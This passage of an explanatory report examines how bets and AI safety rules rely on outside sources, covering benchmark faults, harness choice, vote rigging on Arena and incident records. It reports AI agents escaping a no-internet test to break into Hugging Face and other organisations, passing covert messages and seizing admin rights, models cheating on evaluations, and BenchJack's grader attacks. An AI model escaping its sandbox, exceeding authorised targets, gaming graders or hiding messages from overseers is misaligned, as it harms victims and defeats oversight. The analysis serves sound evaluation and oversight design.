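It would be unfair to blame ISW alone, since it told 404 Media that it objects to the use of its maps for betting and does not consent to it. Meduza (2025) counted nearly 100 open bets on the war in mid-November, with almost $100 million at stake, and reported that DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, had also accused Polymarket of using its data. A think tank that makes maps for newspapers and officials has little reason to guard them heavily. Anyone who writes a rule that relies on an outside source should either ask the operator about its controls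 or assume that they are no stronger than the source's ordinary readers need.

Traders also suspect an earlier ISW update, which showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk on 29 October. Responsible Statecraft notes that two rival maps did not show this advance. But mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line, so the difference justifies checking the update but isn't evidence of fraud.

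### Someone presses a reporter

Bettors may also try to change what an honest person writes. If a contract depends on whether a missile hit the ground, one sentence in a news report can decide who gets paid. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

A bettor can write the reporter an angry message in a minute and send it under a false name. Each message will probably fail, but many people may have money on the same side. If 50 bettors each had an independent 2% chance of persuading the reporter, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a reporter who has rejected ten demands will probably reject the eleventh, but the risk still grows with the number of people trying.

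The pressure may also make a reporter hesitate to correct a real mistake, because the correction would look like giving in. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring evidence that the reporter does not control, such as photographs of the impact site or a statement from the emergency services. It can also require at least two newsrooms to have established the fact separately, so two newspapers repeating the same agency story would not count.

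The same thing could happen to an AI evaluator if a company's product launch depended on one analyst's judgment. The evaluator should sign the report as an organisation and log every request to change it, including requests from the developer. Developers sometimes find real errors, so the evaluator can't ignore their requests.

### Someone moves the price at the moment of reading

Polymarket also offers bitcoin contracts that last only five minutes and pay according to whether the price ends higher than it started. A trader who holds many "up" contracts could buy enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level, then sell the coins after the reading. Edit logs and instrument checks would not reveal the manipulation, because people did trade at the recorded price. The protection has to come from how the rule measures the price.

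One method is to average the price over time. Suppose bitcoin is $20 below its starting price near the end of a contract, and a trader will collect $50,000 if it finishes higher. To hold the price h dollars above its natural level, the trader has to buy coins from everyone willing to sell at the higher price. The number of coins grows roughly in proportion to h, and so does the loss on each coin when the price falls back. The cost per second is therefore about kh², where k depends on how busy the market is and is 5 in this example.

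If the rule uses a single price reading, the trader needs to lift the price by $20 for one second, which costs 5 × 20² = $2,000, far less than the prize. If the rule averages 60 readings, one per second, the trader can lift all of them by $20 for 60 × $2,000 = $120,000. Lifting a single reading by $1,200 would raise the average by the same amount but cost $7.2 million. Spreading the effort evenly is cheapest, but it still costs more than twice the prize.

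In this model, averaging n readings multiplies the cost of the attack by n. The real increase may be smaller, because in a quiet market the price can stay high for several seconds after one large purchase. Averaging also gives less protection when the result is very close. If the average is on course to finish $1 short with six seconds left, the trader must raise each of the six remaining readings by $10, which costs only $3,000.

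Longer contracts make such close results rarer. Typical price changes grow roughly with the square root of time, and a day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a one-day contract is about 17 times less likely than a five-minute one to finish within $20 of its starting price. The rule should also average the starting price, since a trader can win by pushing it down.

The Paris contract used the day's maximum temperature, which a single false reading can decide. A sensor reading 5°C too high for half an hour would have raised the day's average by only 0.1°C.

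Averaging is still the wrong choice for a safety rule that must count every dangerous result. If a monitor scores an AI system's behaviour every hour, a monthly average can hide a single hour of dangerous behaviour.

### What regulators ask of a settlement source

Financial regulators had to think hard about settlement sources after the scandal over LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. A panel of banks submitted their estimates every working day. In 2012 Barclays became the first bank to pay penalties for manipulating the rate, about £290 million in all. Its traders had asked the colleagues who submitted its estimates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' positions.

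When the stakes are large enough, an attacker needs only a little influence over a source. LIBOR had some protection against manipulation. For years, the dollar rate used estimates from 16 banks, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight. Suppose the estimates ran from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight would average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.05% reported 3.30% instead, the calculation would drop its false figure, but the 3.13% estimate would move into the middle eight and raise the average to 3.095%. On three months' interest on $10 billion, that difference is worth $250,000.

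In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They make one administrator responsible for the whole process and require it to manage conflicts of interest. Where possible, the benchmark should be based on real transactions between independent parties, since a bank can invent an estimate more easily than a trade. The administrator should publish its method, explain in advance how it will change that method, and have a procedure for complaints. It should keep its records for five years so that an auditor can reconstruct how it arrived at a figure.

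The principles are recommendations, though some countries have put similar duties into law. Most of the principles would suit an AI evaluator that agreed to have its scores trigger a restriction. They help less with a borrowed source, whose operator never agreed to that role, just as Météo-France and ISW had not agreed to run a benchmark for bettors. Someone who borrows a source can't give its operator new duties, but can check which of the principles the operator already meets.

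The US Commodity Exchange Act makes regulated exchanges responsible for listing only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the rule, expects exchanges to settle cash-settled contracts using a price or figure that is reliable, public and timely. The word "readily" matters because no source is completely safe. The law sets no numerical threshold, but a reasonable interpretation is that a contract fails if a person with ordinary means could expect to profit from manipulating it.

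The weakness of the US approach is that the exchange, which earns fees from every contract it lists, usually makes the first judgment itself. It can certify that a new contract complies and list it without waiting for the CFTC's approval. NPR points out that the Paris bets took place on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange, so even this check did not apply to them.

France treats the matter as a gambling law issue. On 16 July 2026, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's site, which it considers a promotion of illegal gambling. It also said the weather case had revealed that the platform did not verify its users' identities. Investigators are much less likely to catch a manipulator if they can't connect an account to a person. The block will probably do less to prevent manipulation than identity checks would, because Boursorama notes that users can easily get around it,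 and Polymarket has challenged it in court.

### A scoring sheet

The chooser can turn these points into a short sheet and give each answer zero, one or two points.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator gain from a particular outcome? | Yes, and nobody supervises it | Yes, but an independent body checks its work | No |
| Who can change the record? | One employee, or any outsider who can reach the instrument | A few employees, whose changes go into a log | Nobody without a second person's approval and a public log |
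| Does the operator keep the raw data? | No | Yes, but only its own staff can see them | Yes, and outsiders can check them |
| How does it revise results? | It replaces them silently | It announces changes | It separates provisional from final results and keeps old versions |
| Who looks for strange readings? | Nobody | Someone, but often after the consequence | Someone, always before an irreversible consequence |
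| How do the stakes compare with the cost of manipulation? | An attack would clearly pay | The two are close, or nobody knows | An attack would clearly lose money |

For the Paris contract, the airport station deserves two points for conflicts of interest, because Météo-France had no known stake in the bets, and two for raw data, because outsiders could examine the jumps minute by minute. It gets one point for checks on strange readings, because people noticed them but the bets still paid out. It gets zero for access if someone did heat the sensor, and zero for the stakes, based on the figures above.

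The chooser should not add up the points, because an attacker needs only one way in, and excellent records do not make up for a sensor that a stranger can reach. The chooser should fix any row that scores zero before using the source, or keep the consequences of relying on it small and easy to undo. When a developer tests its own AI model, the first row will often be the problem, and the usual remedy is to have someone else run the test or repeat part of it.

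The person who fills in the sheet should score the stakes again whenever another contract or rule begins to use the source. That person should not earn fees from the contract or own shares in the company under test.

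## Using AI evaluation results to trigger consequences

An AI evaluation score can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. The test may contain faulty tasks, the harness may hold the model back, and two reasonable ways of marking the same answers can give very different scores. Anyone who wants a score to trigger a consequence should ask six questions about it, in this order:

1. Who ran the test?
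2. Which tasks did it contain?
3. Which harness connected the model to the tasks?
4. How did the grader (the tests, program, model or person that marks the answers) decide what was right?
5. How certain is the score?
6. Who gains from it?

The choice of harness can determine whether an evaluation result triggers a consequence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score compares the model's moves with those of human players. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that designed the games ran the test itself, on games outside its public set. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, so the result did not come from one lucky run. This evidence is fairly reassuring, though OpenAI benefited from the result because it was launching the model that day. However,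 the harness used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its own models, and Astra's best score with ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%. A rule with an 80% threshold would have triggered with the first harness but not the second.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes engineers' review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts.

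They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems the engineers checked, which were ones that a strong model often failed. Overly strict tests are most likely to be found among such problems, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit also does not show how many of the other 362 problems have tests that accept wrong answers.

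Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model can fairly solve those, a model can score at most about 84% on ability alone, so it could trigger a rule with an 85% threshold only with help from memorized solutions. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their published solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

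OpenAI then audited the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 of them as broken, and experienced engineers classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

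This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered 34.1% of all tasks broken, and for 9.4% of all tasks, this was the fault they named most often. In the other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, the instructions or tests can make a correct solution fail. A model that solved everything else would score about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. If the engineers were right, some models passed tasks that an honest programmer would normally fail, either by guessing well or because they had seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

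OpenAI has an interest in these audits because overly strict tests make its models look weaker than they are. But the second audit is more credible because it also cast doubt on high scores, including OpenAI's own.

Mathematics tests have similar flaws. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a rule that applies to OpenAI's models should count only the problems that the company has not seen.

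### When a benchmark is corrected or withdrawn

Suppose a rule restricts any model that solves at least half of Tier 4. A model solved 20 of the original 50 problems, a score of 40%, and none of those 20 was faulty. On the corrected set of 43 problems, the same 20 answers give it 47%. If it also solves half of the 12 repaired problems, its score rises to 60%. The restriction would then apply, even though the model hasn't changed.

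According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a digital agency, the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking mostly unchanged.

The higher score is the better measure because the model had the ability all along and the faulty problems hid it. A safety rule should therefore use the corrected score. But the rule's owners chose the 50% threshold based on the old problems, so they should first rescore some older models whose dangers they already understand. If the harmless ones now score up to 55% and the dangerous ones at least 65%, the threshold should move to about 60%. If the rule uses a frozen version of the test, the owners should review it earlier than planned when they learn of serious errors.

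The rule also has to work while a correction is under way. FrontierMath was known to be faulty for a month before a corrected score was available. In that situation, the resolver can calculate the score twice, first as if the model had solved all the flagged tasks and then as if it had solved none. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 33 of them flagged, and a threshold of 50. A model that solved 55 of the sound tasks is over the threshold whatever the review concludes. A model that solved 40 of the sound tasks could score anywhere from 40 to 73, so the resolver should leave any existing restriction in place and order a different test.

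Withdrawal of a test is harder to handle. A rule that relied on "SWE-bench Verified, or whichever test OpenAI recommends instead" would have switched to SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and later lost that test too. Its threshold would have been wrong after the first switch because the tasks were different. The drafter should name a successor in advance and set a separate threshold for it. The last valid result should stay in force until someone has run the new test, because withdrawing a poor test doesn't show that the models have become safe.

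### The harness

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

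A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

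OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general system should cope with it. Each is right about the question it is trying to answer, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. A bet on which company leads should use the shared harness. A safety rule should use the strongest harness that a capable customer could build, because someone misusing a model has no reason to choose a weaker one.

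The distinction also matters when people compare scores. TNW admits that it and other outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

A developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold can lower its model's score without tampering with the grader, by testing the model with a poor harness, a low reasoning setting or a small budget. The evaluator should therefore choose the harness and have time to improve it, and old models should be retested when a much better harness becomes available. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

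Scores can also change after they are published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several figures in its launch announcement within about a day. According to TNW, Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live page said 99.99%. ARC Prize's results include 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the better of two real results. That change was harmless, but a similar change near a threshold could decide whether the consequence is triggered, unless the rule fixes the effort setting before the test.

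### Graders that a system can fool

Some systems get high scores without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past cases and sorted the weaknesses into eight classes. Five concern the barrier between the system and the grader:

- The two share an environment.
- The system can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code that the system supplies.
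- The grader trusts reports that the system could have altered.
- The system has more permissions than it needs.

The other three concern the marking. A grading model may follow instructions hidden in an answer, a grading program may look only for certain words, or the checks may not cover the whole task.

The researchers then built BenchJack, an AI agent that audits a benchmark in three stages. First, it studies the benchmark's code to find every point where the grader handles something that the tested system controls. Next, it searches those points for the eight kinds of flaw. Finally, it tries to build an attack that gets a high score without solving anything. The attack must use the benchmark's official entry point and only what a tested model could see and do, so a successful attack proves that the flaw is real.

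BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affected every task caused nearly all the damage, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how unsafe a benchmark is.

After another AI agent patched the benchmarks, the original attacks almost always failed, but BenchJack then found new ones. Vulnerability fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the system being tested well apart from the grader. After up to three rounds of repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four were open to attack. BenchJack found no attack on two of the four benchmarks, though a more skilled attacker might. SWE-bench Verified remained highly vulnerable after the patches. Anyone choosing a benchmark should therefore ask first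 how well it separates the system from the grader, since separation is hard to add later.

These experiments don't prove that any company's published score is false, but real models do cheat. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model that scored 81.4% on SWE-bench after copying about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. They get one detail wrong, saying that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that wrong solutions could pass, when its main finding was that tests rejected correct solutions. The difference matters for a rule about dangerous abilities, because lenient tests cause false triggers and overly strict tests cause missed ones.

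Two checklists can help people who can't run such an audit. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, covers task validity, which means that a system can solve the task only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity, which means that a pass shows the system did the task. Zhu and colleagues found benchmarks that overstated performance by up to 100%. Wang and colleagues offer 30 yes-or-no questions about security and recommend a trial attack before release. The Zhu checklist is better at finding tests that measure the wrong thing, while the Wang list is better at finding tests that a system can cheat. Anyone can also request a run with an agent that does nothing, which should score zero.

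### When the tested model cheats

An evaluator that detects cheating still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, faced this decision when estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

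| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

A rule with a 40-hour threshold would trigger on the second and third estimates but not the first. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But it may understate the danger, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

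METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead relied on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgment was reasonable, but METR could not have reached it by applying a rule based only on a number. A rule should specify how to count cheating, and should send the case to a review panel if a different way of counting would change the outcome. The best remedy is to repair the affected tasks and rerun them.

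### Scores that depend on public votes

Arena, the leaderboard used to settle the bets on the best AI model, hides the models' names until visitors have voted. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that simple software could identify which model had written an answer from its wording, with about 95% accuracy. An attacker could then vote for one model whenever it appeared.

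The researchers simulated this with real past votes and did not touch the live site. Moving the second-placed model into first place took 696 false votes. Because the target appeared in few comparisons, the attacker needed about 45,000 conversations with the site to cast them. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 3,127 votes and 206,000 conversations. The common summary that a thousand votes can shift the ranking is true, but it omits the much larger number of conversations needed.

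If Arena had no defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the recognition software. If Arena refused to count repeated questions, each conversation would cost about $2.20, by the researchers' estimate, and 45,000 of them would cost $99,000. That would be too expensive for small bettors, but a trader with a very large position in one of Arena's multimillion-dollar markets might still profit.

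*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. Arena calculates all the models' strengths together, so a vote between two other models also slightly changes the target model's position. An attacker who rigged votes in every comparison, including those without the target, could improve its rank with only hundreds of votes. In one simulation, a small model rose 15 places, compared with one place without rigging. Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer votes. A contract on whether a minor model enters the top 100 is therefore probably easier to rig than one on first place.

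Which model ranks first can also depend on very few honest votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by deleting two of 57,477 votes. They used a program to find the most influential votes, so deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. Still, if a rule's outcome could depend on a close result, the rule should treat models as tied when the gap between them is within the margin of error.

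AI companies have had an easier way to improve their rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT, found that large companies could test many versions of a model privately on LMArena and publish only the best. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, according to The Decoder's article *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. The article also reports that submitting ten nearly identical entries could raise a model's score by about 100 points, enough to increase its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

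A 100-point gain suggests that the versions really differed or had very few votes. A score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or about six points for 3,000 votes. With that many votes each, the luckiest of ten identical versions would gain about ten points on average. Even ten points would have mattered in August 2025, when nine points separated Google's model from OpenAI's on the list that settled Polymarket's contract.

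Arena disputes the study's claims. It also worked with Huang and colleagues on defences against false votes. Arena already detected bots, limited how often users could vote and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By early 2025 it was also adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. An attack today is therefore probably harder than the simulations suggest, though how much harder is unclear.

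There is no documented case of anyone rigging Arena to win a bet. When Huang and colleagues published their paper, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking for any reason. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) lists several people whom the exchanges caught that year, including a soldier who bet on the capture of Venezuela's president and a former congressman who bet on his own absence from a speech. They had all traded on inside knowledge, and none of the cases involved an AI leaderboard. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that Arena is safe, since false votes are hard to spot and Polymarket's overseas exchange lets people trade anonymously.

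### Developers that assess themselves

AI developers often decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their danger thresholds, and they choose many of the measurements. Anthropic, for example, publishes an index of how much of its AI research its models carry out, and uses its own models to produce the ratings. After its agents attacked real systems during a test, OpenAI built a new evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

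The best argument for self-assessment is access. A developer can test a model months before release, remove its safeguards, read its private reasoning and see how it behaves in the company's own work. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught worrying behaviour in Sol and that the company had shared those incidents. An internal team can also act within hours, while an outside evaluator may have to wait for a contract first.

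The developer picks the test, the settings and when to stop, even though a restriction may cost it a great deal of money. Readers often lack the details they need to check its work. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's documentation for another Astra test "doesn't even include the number of test items".

The number of tests matters a lot for a result such as 0%. A model that breaks a rule in 14% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests without breaking it. After 300 tests with no violations, a similar calculation lowers the highest plausible violation rate to 1%. The developer may also have trained the model on situations like those in the test, in which case a perfect score is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in new ones.

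If a developer rates work with its own model and later replaces that model, the index may rise because the new model rates the same work higher. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the same model for the whole series. Outsiders should also rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

Outside evaluators already check some of this, but on the developer's terms. For its study of Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw reasoning. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

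Results on public tests are easier to check. Epoch AI, for instance, compares the scores that developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with the results of its own runs. Outsiders can do this without the developer's permission once a model is on sale, but they need permission to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

A rule can use a developer's self-assessment if it treats a report of danger differently from a report of safety. A developer that announces its own model has crossed a danger threshold is usually acting against its interest, so the restriction can begin at once. If the developer announces that the model has not crossed the threshold, an outside evaluator should confirm the result. The evaluator's contract should let it send its full findings to the regulator without the developer's approval, though the developer can still ask it to remove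 trade secrets from the public version.

### Allowing for chance

A perfectly honest test can still give the wrong answer by luck. Suppose a test has 43 tasks, as many as the corrected Tier 4, and the rule restricts any model that solves at least half, which means 22. A model's true rate is the share it would solve of a very large number of similar tasks. If that rate is 45%, the chance that it solves exactly k of the 43 is

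C(43, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(43 − k),

where C(43, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 43. Adding up the chances for 22, 23 and so on gives 25%. A model that is below the threshold therefore has a one-in-four chance of reaching it. If it takes five independent tests and one success is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75^5, or about three quarters.

A company can repeat a test until it gets the high score it wants, or report the lowest of several results to avoid a restriction. Fixing the number of tests in advance and combining all the results prevents this. With five tests of 43 tasks each, a 50% threshold means passing at least 108 of 215 tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 45% would do that only about 7% of the time.

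The plain halfway mark is fair for a bet, but a safety rule needs more caution, since a model exactly at the threshold would escape half of the time. With n tasks and a threshold t, luck typically changes the number of solved tasks by about √(nt(1 − t)). To catch about 95% of the models whose true rate equals the threshold, the rule should trigger at

nt − 1.645√(nt(1 − t)),

rounded down. For 215 tasks and a threshold of one half, that is 95. The table shows how often each rule would restrict models with different true rates.

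| Rule | 35% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 43 in a single test | 2% | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| 22 of 43 in any one of five tests | 10% | 77% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 108 of 215 in total | Under 1% | 7% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 95 of 215 in total | Under 1% | 62% | 96% | Over 99% |

The second and fourth rules catch nearly the same share of models at the threshold, but the fourth causes fewer false triggers. It still restricts most models with a true rate of 45%. If that is too many, the test should have more tasks, because a test with fewer tasks needs a lower bar. With only 43 tasks, the formula gives a bar of 16, and a model with a true rate of 35% would reach it 44% of the time.

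These figures assume that each test uses new tasks. If the evaluator has only one set of 43, running it five times shows whether the model got lucky in one run, but not whether those tasks happened to suit it. Adding more tasks doesn't correct for faulty ones either. If a sixth of the tasks reject every correct answer, a model with a true rate of 50% will score about 42% however many tasks it attempts.

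A clause for a 50% threshold might then read as follows:

1. Before the first test, the Evaluator registers the benchmark version, the harness and the reasoning setting with the regulator.
2. The model attempts five sets of 43 tasks that its developer has not seen. All five count, and if someone stops a test early, the Evaluator runs it again in full.
3. The event occurs when the model solves 95 or more of the 215 tasks.
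4. If the model cheats on a task, the Evaluator repairs the task and runs it again within 14 days. Until then, the task counts as solved.
5. If the Evaluator finds a task to be faulty, it removes the task and recalculates the number in Clause 3 with the same formula.

For example, if the Evaluator removed 15 faulty tasks under Clause 5, 200 would remain and the number in Clause 3 would fall from 95 to 88.

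## Using incident reports and monitoring logs

Nobody can repeat an incident the way an evaluator can repeat a test, so a rule about incidents has to rely on what somebody noticed and wrote down. Records of the same incident can disagree about what happened and can appear months apart.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left almost every kind of record. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which use software tools and can work for days without help. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July.

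### Kinds of source

| Source | Who writes it | What it tends to miss | How late it comes | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's disclosure | The company whose model was involved | Incidents the company hasn't looked for or prefers to keep private | Days to months | The company |
| Victim's report | The organisation that suffered the harm | Attacks it didn't notice, and often whose model was responsible | Days, once it notices | The victim |
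| Filing to a regulator | Usually the developer | Events outside the legal definition | Days after the developer finds out | The developer, by sending a correction |
| Press report | Journalists | Technical detail, and incidents nobody tells them about | Hours to months | The newsroom |
| Public database | Editors or software, mostly using press reports | Whatever the press missed | Days to months after the press | The database's operator |
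| Independent investigation | Outside specialists | Questions and dates outside their agreement | Weeks or longer | The investigators, and sometimes the company that let them in |
| Logs and automated monitors | Software | Activity nobody set it to record | Seconds, though people may read it much later | Administrators, and an intruder with enough access |

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how staff reconstructed the intruder's route from more than 17,000 logged events. They could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used or who was running it. A rule that restricts a developer after its model attacks someone therefore could not have relied on that report alone.

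OpenAI could identify the models because it had the agents' own records. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI named its models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

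Victims can't report attacks they don't notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. The two organisations Anthropic had reached did not know about the break-ins. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian government systems also failed to detect an OpenAI agent breaking into a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Hugging Face, another victim, did discover the attack on its own.

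The press can expose what the companies involved have not published, but it also makes mistakes. According to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google confirmed three break-ins during tests by Irregular, an Israeli security firm, only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The same article links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI describes the test that led to that attack as internal and, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, said that its incidents involving Irregular were separate. A reader who used the Irish Times article to count incidents by test firm would get the wrong total.

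Reports from unnamed insiders are harder to check, but sometimes a later document supports them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* relied on such sources for its claim that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. OpenAI's own dates agree with this, since it connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended.

Public incident databases mostly repeat press reports. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to find and summarise news articles. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure, probably because news of the company's later safety changes prompted it. Another entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data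 Theft Risks* (2025), describes flaws that security researchers found and Google repaired. Simply counting entries would give those flaws the same weight as a break-in at a real company.

Companies can also edit their disclosures after publication. Dubach notes that OpenAI updated its account of the attack, and argues that a change does no harm if it is dated and the earlier claim remains on record. Anthropic did this on 3 August, when it corrected the name of a test and added a note about the correction. A resolver should still save a copy of the page on the day they read it.

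Automated monitors are the fastest source, but somebody has to act on their alerts. OpenAI's report describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test and found that agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken over the store with administrator rights. Responders took the store offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet.

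Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, so the company found the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. A rule that relies on a monitor should therefore name the person who must read each alert and set a deadline for reading it. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also fail, because the model may leave out the considerations that matter most.

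### When the 2026 incidents became known

| Case | Date of event | Date of disclosure | First discloser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | 10 September to the government; 24 September to the public | OpenAI to the government; the prime minister to the public |
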